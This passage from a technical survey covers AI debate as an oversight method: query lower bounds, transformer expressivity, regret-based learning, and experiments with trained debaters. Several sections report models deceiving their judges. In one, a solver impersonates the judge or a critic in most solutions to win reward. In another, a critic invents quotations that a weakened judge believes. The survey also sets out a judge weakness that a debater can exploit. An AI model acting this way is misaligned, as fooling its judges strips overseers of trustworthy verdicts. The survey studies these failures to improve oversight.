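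Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can greatly reduce the number of questions if it treats human judgment as a black box. They combine Bob and the judge into one checker that sees the whole tree of subclaims and can talk to Alice without limit. The checker may ask *m* questions about human judgment, each of which can depend on earlier answers. Bob's predictions of human answers count towards *m*, so the result doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where Bob repeats the entire computation.

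Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two leaves ask the same question. The theorem says that, for any such checker, some alternative set of human answers reverses the truth of the original claim but changes the checker's probability of accepting it by at most *m*/ρᵈ. If the checker is to be right with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases, it needs

*m* ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ.

For ρ = 4, five splits and an error of 1 percent, that is at least 1,004 questions, while the sampling protocol needs about 4,700. The ratio between them depends on the allowed error but not on the size of the tree.

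The proof uses the hide-and-seek argument against the checker. In the example with 66 supporting papers, a random group of 17 receives, on average, 17/66 of the checker's expected questions about the 66, even if the checker is more likely to read some papers than others. Some group of 17 therefore receives no more than that share. Reversing the answers for this group makes the conclusion false. Alice behaves as before, so the checker sees no difference unless it reads one of the 17.

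In a deeper tree, Li and colleagues choose a rarely checked block among the first subclaims, then a rarely checked block below each of those, and so on. At every level, the share of the checker's questions that fall inside the chosen blocks shrinks by a factor of at least ρ. If the tree has five levels, with 66 of 99 papers supporting at each, the procedure reverses 17⁵ leaves, or about 1.4 million out of 9.5 billion. A checker that asks one question has at most about a 0.11 percent chance of hitting a reversed leaf.

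The bound applies to each tree, not only to the hardest tree in some class, which is why Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal. If Alice's argument has six levels and all ten subclaims at each split must be true, the checker needs on the order of a million questions, as many as there are leaves. The checker can't avoid this by talking more with Alice or making better estimates. But Alice may have a less sensitive argument for the same claim, and finding it would reduce the number of questions.

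The theorem also clarifies Brown-Cohen and colleagues' belief that prover-estimator debate could at best give a guarantee about averages. A debate that asks about human judgment only once gives the checker an advantage of at most ρ⁻ᵈ, so it can't reliably settle a single question when ρᵈ is large. The sampling protocol can, but only by asking about human judgment many more times. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had also asked for a lower bound on the size of Bob's circuit. The new theorem concerns the number of questions about human judgment, not the number of gates, so it doesn't settle whether prover-estimator debate needs the factor of 2^(3*q*).

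### Ways around the bound

Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might exploit Alice's computational limits. In their proof, she can behave exactly the same whichever set of human answers is correct. A computationally limited Alice may be unable to do this if Bob can test what she knows. The test questions with planted answers in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* are one attempt at such testing, but nobody has turned them into a general protocol. The sampling protocol does not use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

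Another possibility is to use structure in human judgment. The proof may reverse answers in a pattern that no real person would produce. If people answer related questions consistently, the checker could infer many answers from a few and rule out such patterns without asking about every leaf. Classical single-prover proofs go further and use the full internal description of the computation. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgment, because it would essentially require reading the code that implements that judgment.

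Weaker kinds of structure may be enough. With the low-degree oracle of Chen and colleagues, one query can replace many, even if the argument is fragile. They describe it as a first step towards protocols for oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn. No one has yet shown that human judgment is regular enough for this, and a model that predicts most answers well could still fail on the ones a liar chooses.

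Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and reserve debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. Long proofs are among the most sensitive arguments, but a computer can check every step of a Lean proof without human judgment. People would still have to confirm that the formal statement means what Alice says it means.

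## Whether networks of limited size can play honestly

A theorem can bound the running time of an honest strategy without showing that a trained network can carry it out. In their safety case sketch for debate training, Buhl and colleagues say a developer must first establish that some efficient pair of models exists whose play is close to a global equilibrium. This equilibrium is between sets of weights, each of which fixes how a model plays in every debate, rather than between moves in a single debate.

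Buhl and colleagues call for a proof as evidence, whichever protocol and measure of efficiency the developer chooses. For prover-estimator debate, they require Bob to need at most a polynomial factor more compute than Alice. This standard is loose, since a factor of *n*³ allows Bob a billion times Alice's compute on a claim of 1,000 bits. The known bound on the size of Bob's circuit meets the standard only if the number of subclaims per split stays small. They also list as an open problem whether polynomial-time algorithms can construct the debaters.

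Even if such a pair exists, training might not find it. The sketch's evidence that it would, which its authors call weak, is that an equilibrium is easy to compute when a table lists every strategy. A network with a billion one-byte weights has 2^(8 billion) possible settings, too many to list in a table.

### What one pass can compute

Almost all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, then updates all the lists in a fixed number of layers. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on information from others. One pass through the layers produces one new token. A longer input gives the network more positions to work on in parallel, but no more layers.

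Complexity theorists therefore compare a pass to a circuit of constant depth, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. If the network stores each value in a fixed number of bits, one pass can solve only problems in the class AC⁰. These problems have circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, built from NOT gates and from AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. If the number of bits grows with log *n*, the limit is TC⁰, which adds majority gates. AC⁰ circuits provably can't take a majority vote over arbitrarily many inputs.

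Different parts of a code review fall on different sides of these limits.

| Question | What a transformer needs |
|---|---|
| Do all *n* file openings have an ownership check? | One pass |
| Do more than half of *n* reviewers approve? | One pass, with precision that grows with log *n* |
| Can any chain of calls reach a file without passing the check? | Reasoning tokens; a number proportional to *n*² is enough |
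| Any other question that takes polynomial time | A polynomial number of reasoning tokens |

The third question is whether a path exists in a network of one-way links whose points are functions and whose links are calls. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, point out that one pass can't solve this problem in general unless TC⁰ is larger than researchers believe. Nobody has proved that it isn't. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, whether TC⁰ equals P is still open, so one pass might in principle answer every polynomial-time question.

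### What reasoning tokens add

A model that writes intermediate text before answering can use that text as memory, because it reads the earlier tokens back on each pass. Merrill and Sabharwal use this to simulate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The model produces one token per machine step, recording the symbol the machine writes and the direction it moves. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the network adds up the past moves to get that position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads the symbol written at that step.

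A transformer that generates *t* tokens of reasoning can carry out *t* steps of any fixed program. A Turing machine can reproduce those *t* tokens in about *t*² + *n*² steps, up to logarithmic factors, where *n* is the input length. Transformers with a polynomial number of reasoning tokens therefore solve exactly the problems in P, while a logarithmic number adds little or nothing to what a transformer can solve without them.

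The simulation relies on an idealised form of attention that weights the selected positions equally. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 result that the softmax attention used in practice can also simulate any Turing machine if the reasoning can be arbitrarily long. Looped transformers run the same layers repeatedly and carry forward lists of numbers instead of text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that they can do any deterministic computation that written reasoning can do in the same number of iterations, and strictly more when that number is logarithmic. Using them in a debate has a drawback, because Bob can't read reasoning that Alice never writes down.

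These results suggest that honest play in doubly-efficient debate fits in a transformer, since it takes only about *T* log *T* steps. But for a million-step task, that is about 20 million tokens even at one token per step, roughly 80 times the 256,000 tokens that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example of how much text a real model can read at once.

Longer reasoning also doesn't let the weights store more. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that polynomially many tokens suffice to compute any circuit of polynomial size, but the network still has to contain a description of the circuit. A billion one-byte weights hold at most 8 billion bits, so a larger table of unrelated bugs won't fit. A database that Bob can search would solve the problem.

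All these theorems describe how one kind of network handles inputs of increasing length. A real network with fixed precision can easily count the votes of 99 reviewers. The theory doesn't give the number of weights needed for a particular debate or show that training will find the right ones.

### Correct answers and calibrated uncertainty

Honest Alice needs one set of weights that answers every subclaim in her argument correctly. In recursive debate, her token budget has to cover the hardest subclaim, because Bob can steer the debate towards it. Splitting a claim doesn't always make her work easier. In the prime-counting debate, she would need far more tokens than she could write.

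Bob, the estimator, needs calibrated probabilities, and some of these are harder for a language model to produce because of the order in which it writes. If he labels ten subclaims "true" or "false" one after another, the probabilities of the successive words define a probability for each of the 1,024 possible combinations. But each word's probability depends on the words before it, and the corrected version of prover-estimator debate uses marginal probabilities. To compute the exact marginal probability of the tenth subclaim, Bob has to sum over all 512 combinations of the first nine.

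He could instead write 10,000 sample sequences and count, which usually gets within one percentage point. That is good enough for an estimate of 90 percent, but it can't distinguish 99.9999 percent from certainty, which he must do when a fragile argument has a million leaves. He could also learn to state the marginal probabilities directly, but he would also have to be trained to make them agree with the combinations he believes in.

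### Mixed strategies

Some games also require a player to be unpredictable. Suppose a dishonest Alice can put one flaw in either the permissions code or the logging code, and Bob has time to examine only one. The table gives Alice's payoff, and Bob loses whatever she gains.

| | Bob examines permissions | Bob examines logging |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in permissions | −1 | 3 |
| Flaw in logging | 1 | −1 |

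If both players must be deterministic, this game has no equilibrium. When Bob examines permissions, Alice does better by putting the flaw in logging. Bob then does better by examining logging, so Alice moves the flaw back to permissions, and the cycle repeats.

The game does have an equilibrium if the players can randomize between the same strategies. If Bob examines permissions two thirds of the time, Alice earns 1/3 on average wherever she puts the flaw. If she puts it in permissions a third of the time, she earns 1/3 on average whatever he does. She would earn at least 1 if Bob's choice were deterministic and she could predict it.

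A single network can represent Bob's mixture. As Kolaitis and Sengupta note, a transformer deterministically computes a probability for each possible next token, and the system usually samples the token from these probabilities. Bob's network only has to assign probability 2/3 to examining permissions and 1/3 to the alternative. If the developers always take the most likely token instead, the same network examines permissions every time and Alice can exploit it. The decoding rule is therefore a more likely obstacle to mixing than network size. Developers who need deterministic decoding could give each player secret random digits to read, or choose among several networks at random before each debate.

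The judge may need randomness too. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), who train networks as provers and verifiers in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, point out that when a deterministic verifier questions a single prover, a valid protocol must never accept a false claim. Such protocols only work for problems in NP, while a verifier that asks random questions can handle any problem in PSPACE.

### When the adversary is the weaker network

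A player's limits also affect what we can infer from an opponent's success. In a Merlin-Arthur classifier, a verifier called Arthur sees one feature of an input, such as a photograph, and either labels the input or answers "not sure". The feature comes from either a cooperative prover, Merlin, or an adversarial one, Morgana, and Arthur isn't told which. Wäldchen and colleagues, who introduced the method, prove that the features Merlin shows are informative if Arthur is rarely wrong. Their proof doesn't require either prover to be optimal, but it assumes that Morgana isn't much worse than Merlin at finding features.

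Suppose Arthur sorts photographs of boats and cars, and Merlin shows him a patch of blue sky from every boat photograph that has one. If 80 percent of both kinds of photograph contain sky, the patch doesn't help Arthur tell boats from cars. A capable Morgana would show him the sky in the car photographs and fool him 80 percent of the time, so he would learn to ignore it. But if she finds the sky in only one in 20 of the car photographs that contain it, she fools him 4 percent of the time, and he looks reliable.

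Likewise, in a debate, if Bob is a much smaller network than Alice, his failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that there is none. Even copies of one model may differ in strength, because one role may be harder to learn than the other.

### Experiments that vary capacity and training

Hammond and Adam-Day varied the size of the verifier. Their task was to decide whether two graphs of about ten points have the same structure. The verifier's network had too few layers to tell some pairs apart by itself, while the prover's had more. A verifier can solve the task by choosing a random point in one graph and asking the prover for the matching point in the other.

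Larger verifiers learned the task and smaller ones did not. A trained prover helped more than one that answered at random, especially when the verifier couldn't solve the task alone. Capacity clearly explains part of the result, but data matters too, because accuracy jumped when the training set reached about 10,000 examples. The experiment varied the verifier's capacity, not the prover's, so it doesn't show how large an honest prover must be. Debate didn't improve on this task at any verifier depth. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to the questioning method being harder to learn with two provers.

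Their second experiment used language models to check Python programs. For each of 4,877 programming problems, they took a correct solution and one in which GPT-4o-mini had planted a subtle bug, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. Training consisted of eight rounds of expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own successful attempts. The best protocols, in which the verifier questions either one prover or two that aren't opposed to each other, raised accuracy by around 11 percent over a verifier trained alone.

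Debate did worse at first because the verifier rejected too many correct programs. It tended to reject from the start, and expert iteration reinforced this by keeping only the attempts in which its verdict was right. Hammond and Adam-Day then replaced the verdict with the true label in a share of the training examples that started at 80 percent and fell to zero. The share of programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts fell for every protocol, with an especially large improvement for debate. The size of the models had not changed, so the training procedure explains this failure. The change also greatly improved the verifier trained alone, so part of the original advantage of interaction came from a poorly trained baseline.

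### Prover-estimator debate with small models

Guan and Hou trained separate copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as Alice and Bob. The two debated answers to reading-comprehension questions about passages of several thousand words. Larger commercial models judged the final subclaims by majority vote. Training ran for up to 100 iterations. Each iteration updated Bob to reduce his Brier penalty, and every fifth also updated Alice.

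Neither player improved much. Bob's accuracy stayed at about 0.6 and his estimates were often close to 50 percent, even though his prompt contained the passage. Alice's average reward remained mostly negative, and her subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Her behaviour hardly changed from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. Models with three and eight billion parameters also failed to learn reliably.

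The experimental design can't establish Guan and Hou's claim that the failure is "structural" and not merely a result of insufficient scale. Alice was updated only once every five iterations, at most 20 times in the main experiment, and a penalty kept her close to the original model. The judges' verdicts were noisy, and the reward didn't directly require her subclaims to be relevant. None of the models learned at any of the three sizes tested, so comparing them reveals little about capacity. Training the eight-billion-parameter model for 120 iterations took four days and 200 gigabytes of memory, which limited how far Guan and Hou could extend the comparison.

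Bob's training also departed from the theory, because he learned from labels for individual subclaims instead of receiving the negative of Alice's reward. So the experiment is evidence that this training recipe fails, but it doesn't test whether an efficient pair of models exists. Guan and Hou propose a more informative experiment that would first check that the judge's labels are stable, then train Bob on a clean set of subclaims until he is calibrated, and freeze him before training Alice. If Bob still couldn't learn with clean labels and ample training, limited capacity would become a more plausible explanation.

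### Debate training with a stronger model

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) obtained better results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Alice solves competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob argues that her solution is wrong. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles. The judge is a weaker, fixed model that votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share.

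When Alice trained alone with this judge, she learned to deceive it. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob in the game, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before, and Alice kept her gains in accuracy. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent when she trained alone. The same starting model reached 77.3 percent when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for answers that matched the reference solutions.

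The last figure shows that a network of this size can represent a better problem-solver than debate training produced, so the remaining gap of 2.6 points must come from the reward, the training procedure or the need to play Bob with the same weights. The design doesn't separate these three causes.

A further experiment separates ability from reward for Bob. Kenton and colleagues gave him a fixed set of Alice's solutions, and he learned to classify them well when rewarded for correct classifications. When rewarded instead for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. His network could represent the right answers, but learning to argue for them was hard because the judge's verdicts were noisy or hard to change.

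Bob didn't become honest, even though Alice achieved good results. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned more whenever the judge voted against Alice. Late in training he rarely conceded and often quibbled about the wording of a problem. The reward explains this behaviour, since Bob gives up almost all of it when he confirms a correct solution, and a larger network would have the same incentive.

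In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left him less room to explain a subtle error. With the limit in place, neither player made consistent progress against slightly earlier or later versions of the other after about 40 percent of training, and their strategies did not clearly cycle. This is the kind of evidence Buhl and colleagues want for a local equilibrium, but the players had settled on strategies that were only partly honest.

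Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words, which removed most of the extra computation that reasoning tokens provide. Bob then began to invent quotations, and the judge often believed him. When Alice was allowed to reply to his critique, her accuracy rose almost to its level with the stronger judge. The judge's limits explain the change, because the debaters started from the same model under the same reward rule.

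## Debate as a repeated game with a known judge

Alice and Bob may never find an equilibrium strategy, even if their networks are large enough to play one. Game theorists often model the search as a repeated game, in which each player adjusts to the other's past moves. In the simplest version, the debaters know the judge's rule, which never changes, so they can work out how the judge would decide between any two arguments.

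### Three kinds of regret

Suppose Alice defends a code change in 100 debates, earning 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. She argues from test results in 50 of them and from similar earlier changes in the other 50. The table shows how many debates she would have won with each kind of argument if Bob had made the same moves.

| Argument | In the 50 debates where she used test results | In the 50 debates where she used earlier changes |
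|---|---|---|
| Test results | 25 | 30 |
| Earlier changes | 15 | 25 |
| Formal proof | 35 | 10 |

Alice won 25 + 25 = 50 debates. External regret compares this total with what she would have won by using the best single kind of argument every time. Test results would have won 55 debates, so her external regret is 5. Internal regret allows her to replace one kind of argument with another wherever she used it. If she had given a proof wherever she used test results, she would have won 60, so her internal regret is 10. Swap regret allows a replacement for every kind of argument at once. If she had also used test results in place of earlier changes, she would have won 65, so her swap regret is 15.

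*Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) traces swap regret to work on calibrated forecasting. A forecaster who predicts a 10 percent chance of rain on days when it rains 30 percent of the time has swap regret, because changing every 10 percent forecast to 30 percent would have been more accurate.

### From low regret to equilibrium

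In a zero-sum game, low external regret for both players is enough to bring their average play close to equilibrium. Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be Alice's payoff when she plays *a* and Bob plays *b*. She wants *u* to be high and he wants it to be low. After *T* rounds with moves *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ, their regrets are

*R*(Alice) = max over *a* of Σ *u*(*a*, *b*ₜ) − Σ *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ)

*R*(Bob) = Σ *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ) − min over *b* of Σ *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*).

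Adding the two lines cancels the payoffs the players received. Dividing by *T* leaves the most Alice could earn against Bob's average play, minus the least she could earn with her own average play against any reply. This difference, called the duality gap, is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) uses the same argument to show that the gap shrinks at the rate of total regret divided by *T*. If both players have an average regret of 0.1, neither can gain more than 0.2 by deviating from the average strategies.

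The theorem concerns average play, which means making the move from a randomly chosen one of the *T* rounds. The final strategies may be far from equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, players can keep cycling between heads and tails while their averages approach even odds. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) therefore measures the gap separately for the average strategies, the best pair so far and the last pair. Developers usually deploy the last version of a model, so to rely on the theorem they would have to save versions throughout training and choose one at random for each debate.

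Debate stops being zero-sum if, for example, each debater is penalized for length. Low external regret then guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. This can be described using a hypothetical mediator who draws a pair of moves from a known joint distribution and privately recommends one to each player. Neither player gains by committing to a fixed move before hearing the recommendation. If both players have low swap regret, they reach a correlated equilibrium, a stronger condition in which neither gains by departing from the recommendation after hearing it.

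According to *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025), a strategic opponent can manipulate players who minimise only external regret, while players with low swap regret resist these manipulations. In a zero-sum game, however, low external regret is sufficient for an approximate Nash equilibrium. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023) shows that if no player can gain more than ε by committing to a fixed move, the players' separate average strategies form a Nash equilibrium to within 2ε.

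### Too many arguments to list

Standard learning algorithms keep a weight for every possible move and raise the weights of moves that would have done well. With *N* moves, their external regret over *T* rounds is on the order of √(*T* log *N*), but each round takes about *N* steps. In a debate, every possible argument is a move, so even arguments of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, give *N* = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, roughly 10³⁰¹.

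*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives each player a best-response oracle. The oracle takes the opponent's past moves and returns the single argument that would have scored highest against them. It stands in for a capable AI model that can find a good argument without listing every possible one.

*The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) proves that, even with an exact oracle whose calls each count as one step, no algorithm can in general guarantee an average regret below one half in less than about √*N* total steps. For 1,000-bit arguments, that is about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ steps. The paper also gives an algorithm that matches the bound, up to logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on regret of order √*N* for efficient algorithms, but the original theorem concerns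 running time.

The proof for zero-sum games builds a game in which each best response improves only slightly on the last, so an algorithm that follows the oracle's responses needs a very large number of steps. Trying about √*N* random starting points first can reduce that number, but about √*N* steps still remain.

### Follow the perturbed leader

Randomness can help Alice when she has two arguments to choose from. If she always plays the one with the better record so far, Bob can predict it and prepare a rebuttal. She then loses every round, although playing either argument throughout would have won about half the rounds against the same rebuttals, so her average regret is one half. Random bonuses make her choice unpredictable when the records are close.

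This is the idea behind Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, an algorithm that Chen and colleagues take from Kalai and Vempala:

1. Before the first round, give every argument a random bonus, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/η, where η = √(ln *N*/*T*).
2. For each argument, add up what it would have earned against all of Bob's past moves, and add its bonus.
3. Play the argument with the highest total, observe Bob's move, and return to step 2.

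Chen and colleagues assume a "smooth" oracle, which finds the highest total with the bonuses included. With this oracle, the algorithm makes one call per round, and its expected external regret is on the order of √(*T* ln *N*).

For *N* = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, ln *N* is about 693. Setting √(693/*T*) equal to 0.1 gives *T* of about 70,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. Doubling the length of the arguments only doubles the number of rounds needed.

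The bound is the sum of two losses. First, a bonus can make Alice favour a poor argument. The average bonus here is ten wins, but the largest of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bonuses is about (ln *N*)/η, or 6,930 wins. Second, Alice chooses before seeing Bob's next move, and that move may change which argument leads. With exponential bonuses, the chance of a change in any round is at most about η, so she loses up to η*T*, again about 6,930 wins. Together these losses give a bound of 0.2 on average regret, and this simple analysis needs about 280,000 rounds to guarantee 0.1.

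Halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds. In the obfuscated argument with a million leaves, lying reduces Alice's chance of winning by one in a million. For her average regret to be that small, the same formula requires about 7 × 10¹⁴ rounds.

The result depends on a known judge because both players also need to know how the judge would have ruled on arguments they didn't use. If Alice sees only the verdict on her own argument, the standard guarantee in Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) is a regret of 2√(*TN* log *N*). Guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 would then take more than 10³⁰⁶ rounds.

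### Where the bonuses come from

Nobody can draw 2¹⁰⁰⁰ random numbers. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* (Dudík, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2016) identifies this problem and also points out that an ordinary optimiser can't take the bonuses into account. It solves both problems by adding invented opponent moves, in random amounts, to the real history and asking an ordinary optimiser for the best response to the combined record. In debate, this would mean choosing the next argument for Alice that does best against Bob's past objections together with a random selection of made-up ones.

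The method works if there is a small set of opposing moves such that any two of Alice's arguments get different results against at least one of them. When each verdict is a win or a loss, distinguishing 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arguments takes at least 1,000 opposing moves. The regret bound is then at least on the order of 1,000√*T*, so bringing it down to an average regret of 0.1 per round takes about 100 million rounds. Hazan and Koren's bound applies to games without such structure, so the two results are consistent.

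Drawing the random bonuses only once is safe if Bob's moves don't depend on Alice's, but if he learns from her play, he could work out which arguments she favours. A standard remedy is to draw new bonuses in every round.

Chen and colleagues' main algorithm keeps both internal and external regret low. In such a large game, low internal regret alone doesn't show that a debater is playing well. A debater who types random characters has almost no internal regret, because each text is so unlikely that replacing it with a better one hardly changes the total payoff. The algorithm has regret of the same order as Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, but needs about *T* log *T* oracle calls per round. With 70,000 rounds, that is about a million calls per round and more than 50 billion in total.

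### An early test with language models

In December 2023 and January 2024, Chen and colleagues tested whether noise helps in debates between language models, using gpt-3.5-turbo-16k for both debaters and the judge. The debates covered 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Only the debaters could see the passage. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one, for up to five rounds. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer.

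In the control condition, all three models always chose their most likely next token. A second condition added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2, to the probabilities that the debaters saw. In a third, the debaters sampled their words at random, and a fourth combined both kinds of noise. The judge chose the right answer more often in all three noisy conditions than in the control, but the improvement was statistically significant only in the combined condition, where it was largest (*p* = 0.045 on a one-sided test). The judge also abstained less often in that condition.

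This is weak evidence for the theory. A p-value of 0.045 would not remain significant after the usual correction for testing three conditions against one control. The debaters' weights never changed, and five rounds are far fewer than the tens of thousands that the regret bound requires. Random sampling may also have helped the judge simply by varying the wording, even if neither debater moved closer to equilibrium. In a control transcript that the paper reproduces, both debaters quote the same sentence about expense-account lunches in each of the last three rounds.

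### When only a few strategies are worth playing

Swap regret is harder to reduce in large games. Peng and Rubinstein's algorithm takes (log *N*/ε)^O(1/ε) rounds to reach an average swap regret of ε, and they prove a matching lower bound. If *N* = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, ε = 0.1 and the exponent is exactly 1/ε, that is about 10³⁸ rounds.

But most of those 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts are gibberish. In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) ask whether players can learn faster when only *r* strategies are worth playing and nobody knows in advance which ones. In their model, each hidden strategy earns at least 1 whatever the opponent does, and every other strategy earns at most some ρ below 1. They state a swap regret bound on the order of √(*Tr*³ log *r*), which doesn't depend on *N*. Chen and colleagues had analysed a similar case, but their bound was useful only if strategies outside the hidden set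 earned almost nothing.

The algorithm builds a list of good strategies:

1. Start with one arbitrary strategy.
2. For each strategy on the list, ask the oracle what would have done best in its place, giving more weight to rounds in which the player was more likely to use it.
3. Add the answers to the list.
4. If the list has grown, restart an ordinary swap-regret algorithm that chooses only from the list.

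The oracle adds only strategies from the hidden set, because in each of those rounds a hidden strategy would have earned at least 1 and any other strategy would have earned at most ρ. So the list can grow only about *r* times. An ordinary algorithm on *r* strategies has swap regret of about √(*Tr* log *r*), and multiplying this by *r* restarts gives the stated bound. A fuller version also runs Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader over all *N* strategies, which keeps external regret low even if no hidden set exists.

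The published algorithm stops adding strategies after about log *T* rounds, but its proof requires the search to continue until the oracle finds nothing new. For *T* = 230,000, the algorithm stops adding strategies after 12 rounds. If test results work best in those rounds and Bob then changes his objections so that a formal proof works better, the basic algorithm never adds the formal proof, and its regret grows in proportion to *T*. The fuller version can still discover the formal proof through its second component, but its swap-regret bound relies on the same step. Continuing the search would repair the algorithm's proof when a hidden set exists, but would take up to about *r* oracle calls per round.

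Even the repaired bound is practical only when the hidden set is very small. For an average swap regret of 0.1, ignoring constants, it requires about 230,000 rounds with ten strategies and more than 10²¹ with a million. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest thinking of the hidden set as all grammatically correct sentences, which would make *r* far too large.

The model also can't describe both players in a zero-sum debate. In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, even after adding a constant to each player's payoffs. In this model, the total is at least 2 when both players use hidden strategies, because each earns at least 1, but at most 2ρ < 2 when neither does. The model suits a game in which the judge rewards both debaters for making sense, where swap regret is more useful than external regret.

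### The price of an oracle call

Both papers count an oracle call as one step, but in a debate, finding the best argument may be the hardest part of the task. In the factoring example, a single call would give Bob the interval that contains the factor. An approximate oracle is enough if its errors are small. In the bound of Dudík and colleagues, an oracle whose answers fall short of the best by ε in total adds at most ε to the regret of each round. But if Bob misses the one flaw in an obfuscated argument, he loses the debate, so his error there is close to 1.

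The fixed payoff table also means the debaters face the same question in every round, but in training they face many questions and have to learn a general strategy. We can model this by treating each possible setting of a network's weights as one move. With a billion one-byte weights, *N* is 2^(8 billion), and the formula gives about 550 billion rounds for an average regret of 0.1. An oracle call in this game would have to find the best possible network against all the opponent's past versions, which is at least as hard as a complete training run.

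Turn-taking creates a similar problem. If Bob replies after reading Alice's 1,000-bit message, his strategy must specify a reply to each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages. The logarithm of the number of strategies is above 10³⁰⁰, so the regret bound becomes useless. A trained debater can generalise from one message to similar ones, but the payoff table doesn't represent similarity between messages.

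### Equilibrium and truth

Lechner and colleagues point out that both papers assume the equilibrium answer is correct. This assumption fails if the judge has a weakness that Bob can't correct. Suppose the judge accepts a false claim 70 percent of the time when Alice attaches an official-looking certificate to it, whatever Bob replies. If no other argument does better for her, she has no regret about using the certificate every time. Bob has no regret either, because no reply would have helped him. Their play is therefore an exact equilibrium in which the judge accepts 70 percent of Alice's false claims.

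## Debate when the judge's standard must be learned

The players in these repeated games can work out how the judge would rule on any exchange of arguments. In the model of Lechner and colleagues, the players know only that the judge belongs to a certain class, and they have to learn which arguments work and which answers are right from one verdict per debate.

### What the debaters see

Each round has four steps:

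1. A question *x* arrives.
2. Alice, the proposer, labels it 0 or 1.
3. Alice and Bob take turns giving *n* arguments each, from a finite set of possible arguments.
4. They learn the judge's verdict, which is also 0 or 1.

Nobody ever tells them the true label. If Alice's label is wrong, the round counts as a mistake even if the judge agreed with her. The aim is to make as few mistakes as possible over *T* rounds.

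The verdict depends on what the debaters argue, so the same judge can be right after one exchange and wrong after another. The model only requires that for each question there is exactly one label *y* such that

∃*p*₁ ∀*r*₁ … ∃*p*ₙ ∀*r*ₙ *v*(*x*, *p*₁, *r*₁, …, *p*ₙ, *r*ₙ) = *y*.

Here *v* is the judge's verdict, the *p*'s are Alice's arguments and the *r*'s are Bob's. Alice can defend exactly one label against every possible reply, and the model assumes this label is true. It therefore excludes any judge with a weakness Bob can't correct, such as the one who trusts official-looking certificates.

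### Forty libraries

Suppose people at the software company keep asking whether code that calls a certain set of 40 libraries is safe. One of the 40 may be on the reviewer's list of insecure libraries, in which case the right answer is "unsafe". The reviewer checks only the libraries that the debaters mention, and Alice and Bob can each mention one per debate. The verdict is "unsafe" if either names the listed library, and "safe" otherwise. There are 41 possible judges, one for each library that could be on the list and one for an empty list.

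If the company revealed the right answer after each debate, Alice would make at most one mistake. She and Bob need 20 debates to rule out all 40 libraries if they see only the verdicts. If Alice alternates between "unsafe" and "safe" during those debates, she makes at most ten mistakes, whichever answer is right.

No plan without randomness can guarantee fewer than ten mistakes. Suppose the first 19 verdicts are all "safe". At least two libraries remain untested, so both answers are still possible when Alice gives her 20th label. Each of her 20 labels is wrong under one of the two answers, so she has made at least ten mistakes under at least one answer.

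### The debate learning dimension

Lechner and colleagues generalise this reasoning with a tree of possible histories. Each node holds the next question and the verdict on the last debate. It has a branch for every combination of a label and a full exchange of arguments that the debaters could produce. For each path, at least one judge in the class must agree with all the verdicts along it.

For a path *q* from the root to a leaf, let *m*(*h*, *q*) be the number of labels on the path that are wrong if *h* gives the true labels. The depth of the tree is

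min over *q* of max over *h* of *m*(*h*, *q*),

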